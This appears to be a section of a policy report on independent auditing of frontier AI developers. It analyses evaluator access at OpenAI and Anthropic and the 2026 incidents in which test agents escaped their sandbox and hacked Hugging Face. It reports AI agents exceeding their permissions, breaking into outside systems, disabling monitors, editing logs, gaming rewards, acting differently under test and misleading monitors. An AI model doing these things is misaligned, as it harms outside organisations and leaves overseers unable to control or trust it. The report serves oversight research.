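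All four tasks at OpenAI concern models and technical safeguards. As OpenAI describes them, none covers who approves a release or whether anyone can refuse. An evaluator might still find evidence of this, most likely by talking to staff, but OpenAI restricts those conversations. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

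Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that managers ignored a safety objection. Apollo still cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, which would alert careful readers. But the only evidence of an overruled objection is often in people's memories and messages, so the rule restricts findings about governance more than findings about models.

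OpenAI can also ask for redactions. It may ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish anything about it. Transluce's full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors could learn that an internal model is dangerous without customers or the public finding out.

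Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before publication. This makes sense for a flaw in the monitoring software, but much less for a finding that the chief executive overruled the safety team, where the delay could easily last until after the disputed launch. OpenAI's terms fall well short of those in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its conditions would allow only a time-limited redaction process to protect specific interests such as privacy and security, and would give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

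METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is also taking no money for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides workspace. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but advice to a developer gives outsiders little assurance.

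### What the evaluators have reported about governance

OpenAI's four assessors had little time to report anything by early December. Transluce was only due to start that month, and Apollo's four-month assessment runs into 2027. METR has published more about Anthropic, mainly on how well the company judges its own risks.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI that automates AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample size, the questions and the framing made the results weak evidence about the level of risk.

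In November METR had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is partly a finding about governance, because a threshold can trigger precautions only if someone at the company recognises that a model has crossed it.

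METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it. Investors trust financial auditors in a similar way because they never see the auditor's working papers, but an inspector can re-examine those papers, and METR has no such inspector.

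These reviews show that an outsider can publish a disagreement with a company's safety judgement. They don't establish who at Anthropic made each decision, or whether anyone who objected could have stopped it.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, before either programme began, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a way to describe how much an audit can establish. They want private auditors to verify developers' safety claims using confidential information, and to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The higher the level, the more the auditor sees and the less she has to take on trust. For claims about management, the levels would work roughly like this:

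| Level | What the auditor sees | How far she goes beyond documents | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system, and internal information that the company mostly supplies | Tests of the system and perhaps a few interviews | The system has certain properties, if the company's information is right |
| AAL-2 | More internal information, including on the company as a whole | Interviews and decision records that she asks for herself | How well the company manages its risks, with less reliance on its word |
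| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Direct checks of most claims against systems and records | The same, with few untested assumptions |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with checks that would expose hidden evidence | Checks that work even if managers lie | The company has not deceived her about anything important |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. METR's recent work at Anthropic is probably close to AAL-2, and Transluce's pilot closer to AAL-1.

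They also want findings to expire, because a conclusion about a model can become misleading within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. Each finding should therefore state the conditions under which it holds. Findings about governance usually last longer, though a new chief executive could invalidate one immediately.

The proposal's co-authors include staff at METR, Apollo, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. They know the work well, but their employers could gain from a growing market for audits.

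### Testing one claim: "the safety team can block a release"

Suppose the invented AI developer makes this claim in its safety framework. At AAL-1, the company gives the auditor its sign-off policy, its role chart, and the minutes of a March meeting at which the head of safety delayed a model by nine days. He tells the auditor that he can refuse any release. She tests the model and confirms that the fault that caused the delay is gone. If the minutes are accurate, she can conclude that the company has a rule and has used it at least once. But the company chose which minutes to show her, so she cannot tell how many other objections failed.

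An AAL-4 auditor would start with evidence that the company cannot easily stage, such as records of computing use, which show every model that ran on the company's chips. She might find 43 models in those records but only 40 in the release log, because engineers had been using three research models for months without sign-off.

She then reads the messages and draft minutes around every decision, and interviews people she chose herself, including some who have left. She learns that the safety team objected five times in the year. Two objections led to changes, two releases went ahead anyway, and the head of safety withdrew the fifth objection after a phone call from the chief executive. The signed forms show none of this, because the head of safety eventually signed all of them.

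Next she checks the release software by trying to publish a dummy model without the safety team's approval. The software blocks the request from an ordinary engineer's account but allows it from the account of an administrator who works for the head of products. So the safety team can't stop a release if the head of products decides to get around it.

She could also run a drill. With the board's agreement, the head of safety refuses a minor update, and the product team does not know that the refusal is a test. The auditor watches whether the update stays blocked and who tries to reverse the decision. The result is useful but limited evidence, because managers who accept a week's delay to a minor update may behave differently when a $500 million launch is at stake. The best evidence would be a past case in which the safety team stopped an expensive release against the chief executive's wishes.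 If the company has never had such a dispute, even this auditor cannot be sure how one would end.

Many of these checks are possible now. For example, an AAL-2 auditor could choose her own interviewees and try the dummy release. Checks that rule out deception are much harder, such as proving that the computing records include every chip the company uses.

Deeper access also creates risks for the company. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds secrets from several developers would be an attractive target. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. The dummy release needs hardly any secret information,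 so security is a poor reason to refuse it.

### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants.

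METR depends on Anthropic for access, though not for money, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The need for access could matter just as much, because if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose the information that makes its reports worth reading. So far, METR does not seem to have lost access because of its criticism, since Anthropic let METR staff in five months after the unfavourable May review. A conclusion that would delay a major launch would be a harder test.

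Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which also partners with it to sell services based on its models. Accenture would probably not meet the open letter's request that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Individual Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval before they start work there. This is reasonable as a security check, but OpenAI could also use it to keep out a known critic.

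Even a fully independent evaluator may change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a regulator that can order a bank to change. METR can publish a report, but Anthropic can continue without changing anything in response.

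### When the developer chooses and pays

Charities and donors may not be able to pay for regular checks of every developer. One proposed solution is the independent verification organisation, a private body that a state licenses to certify AI developers. In most versions, including Connecticut's 2026 pilot, the developer chooses and pays the body that certifies it.

The objection is that lenient verifiers will get more business. Suppose a state licenses five verifiers, which each charge $2 million a year. One of them discovers the administrator's account and refuses to certify the invented company until the software is fixed. The company can switch to another verifier next year, and the other developers will hear about it. The strict verifier may keep its standards and lose clients, or look less closely. A state could revoke the licence of a verifier that missed something obvious, but only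 if it found out about the failure.

Financial auditors face the same temptation, but an accounting firm with 500 clients can afford to lose one. There are only a few frontier developers, so a specialist verifier might get a fifth of its income from a single client.

Having developers pay for outside checks is still popular for good reasons. Taxpayers do not have to fund the checks, the companies that create the risk bear the cost, and private firms can hire specialists faster than most governments can. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay them. These measures would reduce the pressure on a verifier,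 but some will remain as long as the developer can choose another one next year.

### Insurers, government examiners and assigned auditors

A law could instead require developers to insure against the harm their models cause, which would put the insurer's own money at stake. If the insurer thought there was a 1 per cent chance of paying out $1 billion in a year, its expected loss would be $10 million. If a safety team with real power to refuse would halve that chance, making sure the power was real could save the insurer an expected $5 million, easily enough to pay for a dummy release and some interviews.

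Insurance works best for harms that are fairly common and not too large. If a policy has a limit of $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an escaped model does $1 billion of damage or $500 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. It also has few past losses on which to base a price. Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' pending requests to exclude it. If insurance were compulsory and nobody would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban, and lawmakers would probably respond by lowering the required cover.

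Government examiners do not need to win clients, and the law can let them demand records and order changes. They are the closest match to Amodei's comparison with banks. But governments struggle to pay as much as AI companies, and the EU's AI Office has few evaluators. Examiners can also find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had not acted forcefully enough.

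A third option is for a regulator to assign private auditors and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. Good evidence for this comes from environmental auditing. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied 473 polluting factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the result does not show how much assignment would achieve without the repeat checks.

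With AI, a regulator would have very few qualified evaluators to assign, and some of them would have ties to the company or its rivals. Checking an auditor's work would also be harder than measuring the smoke from a chimney again, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, as METR and Anthropic did about the early warning threshold. Governance claims are often easier to recheck. If an assigned auditor reported that the release software had blocked her dummy model, the regulator could send someone else to try releasing it from the administrator's account.

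## The 2026 incidents: how company governance performed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI models under test had reached other organisations' systems without authorisation. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's models were attempting a set of very hard hacking exercises when they got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers. OpenAI has published a timeline, and more details have come from journalists, employees and two lawsuits. Some of the most serious claims about OpenAI's managers are still allegations.

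### What OpenAI's framework required

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in a field such as cybersecurity. Only a model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards against severe harm during development.

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, and wrote that its later Astra models may have critical capabilities in cybersecurity. This suggests that OpenAI had rated the research model below critical. If so, its framework probably required few safeguards while the model was only being tested. The invented company's sign-off rule had the same gap.

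OpenAI deliberately left its usual safeguards off because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, according to its first statement, on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). That is a good reason to remove filters that make a model refuse hacking tasks, since refusals would make it look less capable than it is. It is a much weaker reason to leave off monitoring, because software that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff does not change the score. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

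The Safety Advisory Group, which advises on risk under the framework, and the board's Safety and Security Committee might both have asked about the lack of monitors during the tests. OpenAI described their role after the attack, when the committee oversaw the investigation and received regular briefings. The company did not name anyone who had approved running the tests without monitors.

Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta's 2025 agreement with OpenAI required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A committee can formally meet that requirement while spending its time on models that are about to go on sale.

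### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its technical report.

| Date | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave each other messages and reach the internet, both without permission | One internal team |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage | The leaders of the response, who did not know about the message board |
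| 8 July | Agents regain internet access after OpenAI's repairs | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it | Nobody had yet linked the attack to OpenAI's models |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts an investigation, and staff begin stopping the tests | Security staff |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its models to the attack, notifies Hugging Face and goes public | Everyone |

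OpenAI had about six weeks between the late-May observation and the July outage to work out what its agents were doing. After the outage, the security team removed exposed credentials and repaired the affected service, and the tests resumed. Its leaders treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software. If they had known what the other team saw in May, they would have had a strong reason to keep the tests paused until they understood the agents' behaviour.

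OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. It wrote that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early signs contributed to the attack, and that, in hindsight, some of those signs should have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI says its own security team discovered the attack by following up the alert of 19 July. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The Decoder, citing Reuters, adds that Hugging Face had already called in the FBI. Both accounts could be true if the alert was genuine but came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Either way, OpenAI's controls did not detect the attack while it was happening.

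OpenAI's timeline may also start too late. It dates the first activity involving Hugging Face to 10 July. Three weeks after OpenAI published its findings, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that outside researchers had since found that OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May.

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help check what the models had done, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, to investigate the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood Research published a separate report. As OpenAI describes these assignments, none covered its managers' decisions.

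### The warnings to executives

On 29 September, the day OpenAI signed the White House accord, the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no new security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the report.

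The newspaper saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the employees warned of the problem. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends more on the employees' own account. It is also unclear whether the emails were about the tests that led to the attack, because the executives were reportedly worried about release dates and OpenAI never planned to release the research model. But the employees had identified the right weakness, since OpenAI later confirmed that its monitors were not running on the July tests.

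The emails and the late-May observation may be separate warnings. OpenAI has acknowledged that a team saw the agents misbehaving, but this does not confirm that executives overruled two employees.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Sam Altman was not closely involved, according to employees cited in 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). This does not show that either Brockman or Stuckey received the emails or approved the July tests. Independent researchers also said that OpenAI at first dismissed them when they reported flaws exposing its employees' internal messages.

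### What an auditor could have found in June

Suppose an auditor had visited OpenAI in mid-June, after the first warning signs but before the attack. She would probably have started with the Preparedness Framework, the membership of the two safety bodies and the minutes of their meetings. These could all have been in good order. She would have learned from them how OpenAI decides whether to release a model, but little about a research model it did not plan to release.

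The company's description of its monitoring would also have reassured her, because the monitoring covered many large training runs and most coding agents. To find the gap, she would have needed to compare a list of every training run and test that month with a list of those that had monitors. She would have found the unmonitored hacking tests within an afternoon. This is the same method as sampling from the release log rather than the folder of signed forms.

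The test results also showed that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. OpenAI now thinks that its models' persistence on tasks they could not solve helped to cause the attack. An auditor could have noticed how many exercises were unsolved and asked what the models did when they got stuck, though in June few people would have seen this as a security question.

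She could have learned of the May observation only by talking to the team that made it or reading its messages. The employees' emails would have been even harder to find, because executives had little reason to volunteer them. The agreements OpenAI signed with outside evaluators in November still restrict whom the evaluators may talk to and what they may publish about it.

### What OpenAI changed

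OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. It plans to centralise its incident response, according to OpenAI's technical report.

The most promising change is that responders are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The two employees apparently had to persuade executives that a test was dangerous, but under this rule a test stops unless someone can show that it is safe. An auditor could check the rule by triggering a realistic alert without warning and timing the response. She should also find out whether an executive facing a launch deadline can order the responders to continue.

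OpenAI also paused some of its training. Its largest planned run was still on hold in August, and by the end of September the company had announced that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to 凤凰网. The response went well beyond paperwork, since these decisions delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money.

It is harder to know how much the monitors would have helped in July. OpenAI estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it made that estimate after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and an older version of the system might have done worse. The new rules also depend on agents being unable to switch off the monitors. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

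### Anthropic, Meta and a shared contractor

Meta told one of its models to hack an imaginary company in a test, and the model broke into a real company whose website had the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta blamed Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests, for wrongly allowing the model to use the internet. Anthropic blamed the same mistake for three cases in which its models hacked outside companies. Irregular's spokesperson said the company had resolved the issues and was developing new standards for safe testing.

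For these cases, a reviewer would probably have read the contract with Irregular, its security credentials and the test plan. If the plan specified no internet access, these documents would have described a safe test. Staff could have found the mistake by trying to open an outside website from the test environment before the model started work. Anthropic was certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which has controls on suppliers, but a company can review a supplier thoroughly and still not check how the supplier has set up a particular test.

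Blaming the contractor leaves open who at Meta or Anthropic should have checked its work. In the TSB case, the British regulator fined the manager who had relied on his supplier's word. In their public explanations, neither Anthropic nor Meta identifies a manager responsible for checking the contractor's work. There is also no public evidence that anyone at either company warned of the problem beforehand, an important difference from OpenAI.

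One contractor's mistake affected two competing developers, Meta and Anthropic. An auditor who visited only Meta would have had no reason to learn about Anthropic's cases, so shared suppliers need some separate scrutiny.

### No rule, a broken rule, or no power to stop

These failures need different remedies. If the company had no rule, it has to write one. If staff did not follow a rule, the company has to find out why. If someone saw the danger but could not stop the work, the company has to give that person more authority.

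| What went wrong | Type of failure | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ran no monitors on its hacking tests | Design: apparently no rule required them | OpenAI confirms it |
| The leaders of the July response did not know what a team had seen in May | Design and operation: OpenAI had a response plan, but has since made its rules clearer and changed how it applies them | OpenAI confirms it |
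| Tests went ahead after two employees objected | Authority: they could warn executives but not stop the tests | The New York Times saw the emails; the workers say nothing changed |
| Irregular gave models access to the internet | Operation: the contractor set up the tests wrongly | Meta and Anthropic both say so |
| Meta's imaginary target shared its name with a real company | Probably design: a rule to check invented names would have prevented it | Meta confirms the mix-up |

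A document review is best at finding missing rules, if the reviewer asks about the right activity. To find broken rules, the reviewer has to compare the records with what people did. Failures of authority are the hardest to find, because a policy that invites staff to raise concerns looks the same whether or not managers act on them. OpenAI's two employees raised their concerns by email, so an auditor who counted reports could have taken those emails as evidence of a healthy risk culture.

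The categories also overlap. The executives who reportedly refused to delay the tests could have required monitors, so the lack of a rule requiring them may have been partly their choice. If OpenAI had given its head of safety the power to halt any unmonitored test, the employees could also have taken their objection to that person.

### Who has answered for it

No manager at the three companies appears to have lost a job or paid a penalty over the incidents. The lawsuits are against OpenAI as an organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board has the safety committee.

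LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI from causing unauthorised access to other people's computers. It alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The May observation and the emails could therefore matter a lot in court. OpenAI's admission that it should have responded earlier suggests carelessness, but LASST has to prove more than that. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

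California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state argues that this conduct makes OpenAI a public nuisance, and asks a judge to order changes and take away any profits from the risky practices. A public nuisance claim may suit the case better than SB 53, whose definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires injury or a catastrophic risk. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

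OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards, and said the company would continue to work with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta did have similar incidents. But OpenAI has confirmed that one of its teams saw warning signs weeks beforehand, and neither of the other companies has disclosed anything comparable.

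Other authorities are still gathering evidence. California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports an investigation by Alabama. The EU's AI Office was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in early December.

So far OpenAI has borne the consequences as a company, through legal costs, delayed research and bad publicity. Its shareholders would bear a large fine, while whoever decided to run the tests without monitors might pay nothing. If a British bank had done this, its regulator could have started its investigation with the responsible senior manager. The American authorities have to work out who was responsible from emails and interviews.

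### The failures nobody has disclosed

All these cases are public because someone detected the activity and disclosed it. In OpenAI's case, the victim did so first. A smaller company with no security team might never have noticed the break-in, or might have blamed ordinary criminals. A developer with poor logs would also find fewer incidents, so a short list of disclosures is not a sign of good governance.

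The public cases are probably a small part of the total. Google has disclosed a similar incident, according to 凤凰网. The San Francisco Focal's *California Sues OpenAI Over Rogue AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that 80 or more cyber incidents are behind the state's lawsuit. Lotz refers to reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of agents misbehaving. Many may be trivial, but outsiders cannot check how the companies classify them.

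The public record also leaves out cases where oversight worked. If an engineer at Google or Anthropic objected to a test in June and a manager stopped it, no one had to report it. Researchers therefore cannot work out how often developers ignore warnings, or whether OpenAI ignores them more often than its competitors do. Rice and Weber's research on financial controls had the same limitation. Developers could help by reporting each year how many tests they stopped after staff objected, and how many they allowed to continue despite objections.

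## Whether governance requirements address the control problem

In OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026, the models did things that nobody had asked them to do, and the people in charge failed to notice or stop them in time. Governance requirements deal mainly with what people do, so they help with the control problem to the extent that losing control of a model depends on avoidable human decisions. Experts disagree about how much it does.

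### What governance adds to technical safeguards

A monitor that detects a misbehaving agent is useful only if someone acts on the alert. Suppose the invented AI developer receives an alert at 2 a.m. on a Saturday because a model in training has opened a connection it should not have. Someone must be responsible for reading the alert, know about any earlier odd behaviour, and have the authority to halt a run costing $400,000 an hour without first waking an executive. OpenAI's response leaders, for example, did not know in July what another team had seen in May.

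Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how a hypothetical US government project to build very advanced AI could provide all this. Technical staff would report to leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in the computing behind a model, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. They would have to report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to require a pause, to give leaders some warning. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could stop the project from training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions.

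She also proposes a dissent channel that must resolve concerns as well as record them, with a representative to argue the case for staff who want to stay anonymous. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives apparently had nothing like this. For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, the system American intelligence agencies use to alert the president. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A company could copy most of these arrangements, but its board would not have authority from Congress and might answer to founders who control the votes.

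Governance can also cover models that customers never use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies may use their best models internally for long periods, with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight. This concern has become more pressing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

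The advocacy group ARI wants federal law to cover internal use too. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that each large developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework, and that senior federal officials be able to halt training, internal use or release in an emergency. An order to halt would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, which could be hard to produce if a model hides what it is doing. ARI therefore also wants safety frameworks to state when work must stop, for example while a company and its examiners disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

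### Procedures do not show what a model has learned

A company's documents describe what its people do, but even the people who trained a model do not fully know what it has learned. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Mills reports that more capable models get better at gaming rewards, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. A developer could therefore record every test, reward and approval accurately, and a reader still could not tell whether the model had learned to do the task or to game the reward.

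The model may also be able to alter some of the records. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) writes that today's AIs can edit their own logs to conceal their activities and can take over the computers they run on to change the tests meant to assess them, and that they sometimes do so without being asked. An auditor who trusted those logs would be relying on evidence that the model had altered.

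Compliance paperwork can mislead even when an AI system isn't concealing anything. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance procedures had allowed serious safety problems to persist. The researchers called this the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

However, managers can limit what a model can do without knowing what it has learned. They can require the company to store logs on a machine the model cannot write to, and an auditor can check this by trying to change an entry from the model's account. Such limits, like the ceiling on Terminal 3's payroll agent, work only while the model cannot get around them. That is becoming less certain. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Requiring access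 limits is therefore more useful than requiring policies, but probably only up to some level of capability that nobody has identified.

### When models recognise a test

Tests of the model itself would fill much of this gap if models behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use, but in 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models were less likely to act covertly when they thought they were being tested. Mills's sources said that some unreleased models also hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for human monitors. The companies have not published the evidence for this claim, so outsiders can't judge how common the behaviour is.

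A test result can be weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an evaluator tests a model 1,000 times for misbehaviour and finds none. If the model cannot tell a test from ordinary work, she can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such cases. But if it recognises 900 of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. If it recognises all 1,000, she has learned nothing about how it behaves the rest of the time. She may not know how many it recognised, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

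Developers can partly allow for this by estimating how often a model recognises tests, building tests from records of real work, and monitoring how the model behaves in actual use. None of these methods is certain to catch a model that is good at hiding. The assessment of chemical and biological risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

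Managers also have to decide in advance how to treat an uninformative test. If the company's rule is to release a model unless tests reveal a danger, an uninformative test counts as a pass. If the rule requires positive evidence of safety, the same test counts as a failure, and the head of safety has grounds to refuse the release. The stricter rule is easy to write but could delay many releases.

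### When AI does the research

Human oversight also becomes harder as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Google reported in October 2026 that its AI research and development had not accelerated significantly from end to end. Parts of the work were being automated, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

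That figure measures involvement, which can be much less than oversight. An engineer who types "fix the failing test" and accepts the result without reading it has still steered the change. The other 12 per cent apparently had no human steering, which would be 1,200 changes a month at a company that makes 10,000.

The October findings may also be going out of date. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI that helps design, train and debug its successors, a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. This could be consistent with the October report if AI is doing more of the work while the research gets harder. But the article also links self-improvement to a faster launch schedule, which fits less well with a finding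 of no acceleration.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published different measures of AI's role in their work. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models write more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that AI leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. OpenAI reported that agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months. In an outside assessment, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at about twice their historical rate since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

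These numbers matter for oversight because people do not read faster as output grows. At the invented developer, a reviewer who checks 16 changes in an eight-hour day has 30 minutes for each. If the number of changes rises elevenfold and the company hires nobody, she has less than three minutes for each, about as long as the bank's loan officers have for an application. The experiments on radiologists and recruiters give little reason to expect that she would catch a well-hidden flaw. According to Piper, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to eventually reduce the human role to reading experimental results and reports that AIs have written. A manager could then be formally accountable for research he could not independently check.

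ARI proposes that large developers report to the government every quarter on how far they have automated their research, and within four business days of discovering a material change. The model is the financial reports that listed companies file. Companies would report figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a person examines. They would also have to report on four conditions for meaningful oversight:

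- people can and do intervene before an AI's work enters the wider research process;
- the amount and speed of the work still allow a supervisor to assess each action properly;
- the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
- the review rules give people real control over decisions the AI makes by itself.

A regulator could use the second condition to question whether three minutes was enough time for the reviewer. The filings would be confidential, except for public summaries of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight. A company could be penalized for knowingly making false statements but not for a truthful disclosure alone, so it would have one less reason to keep bad news out of the record.

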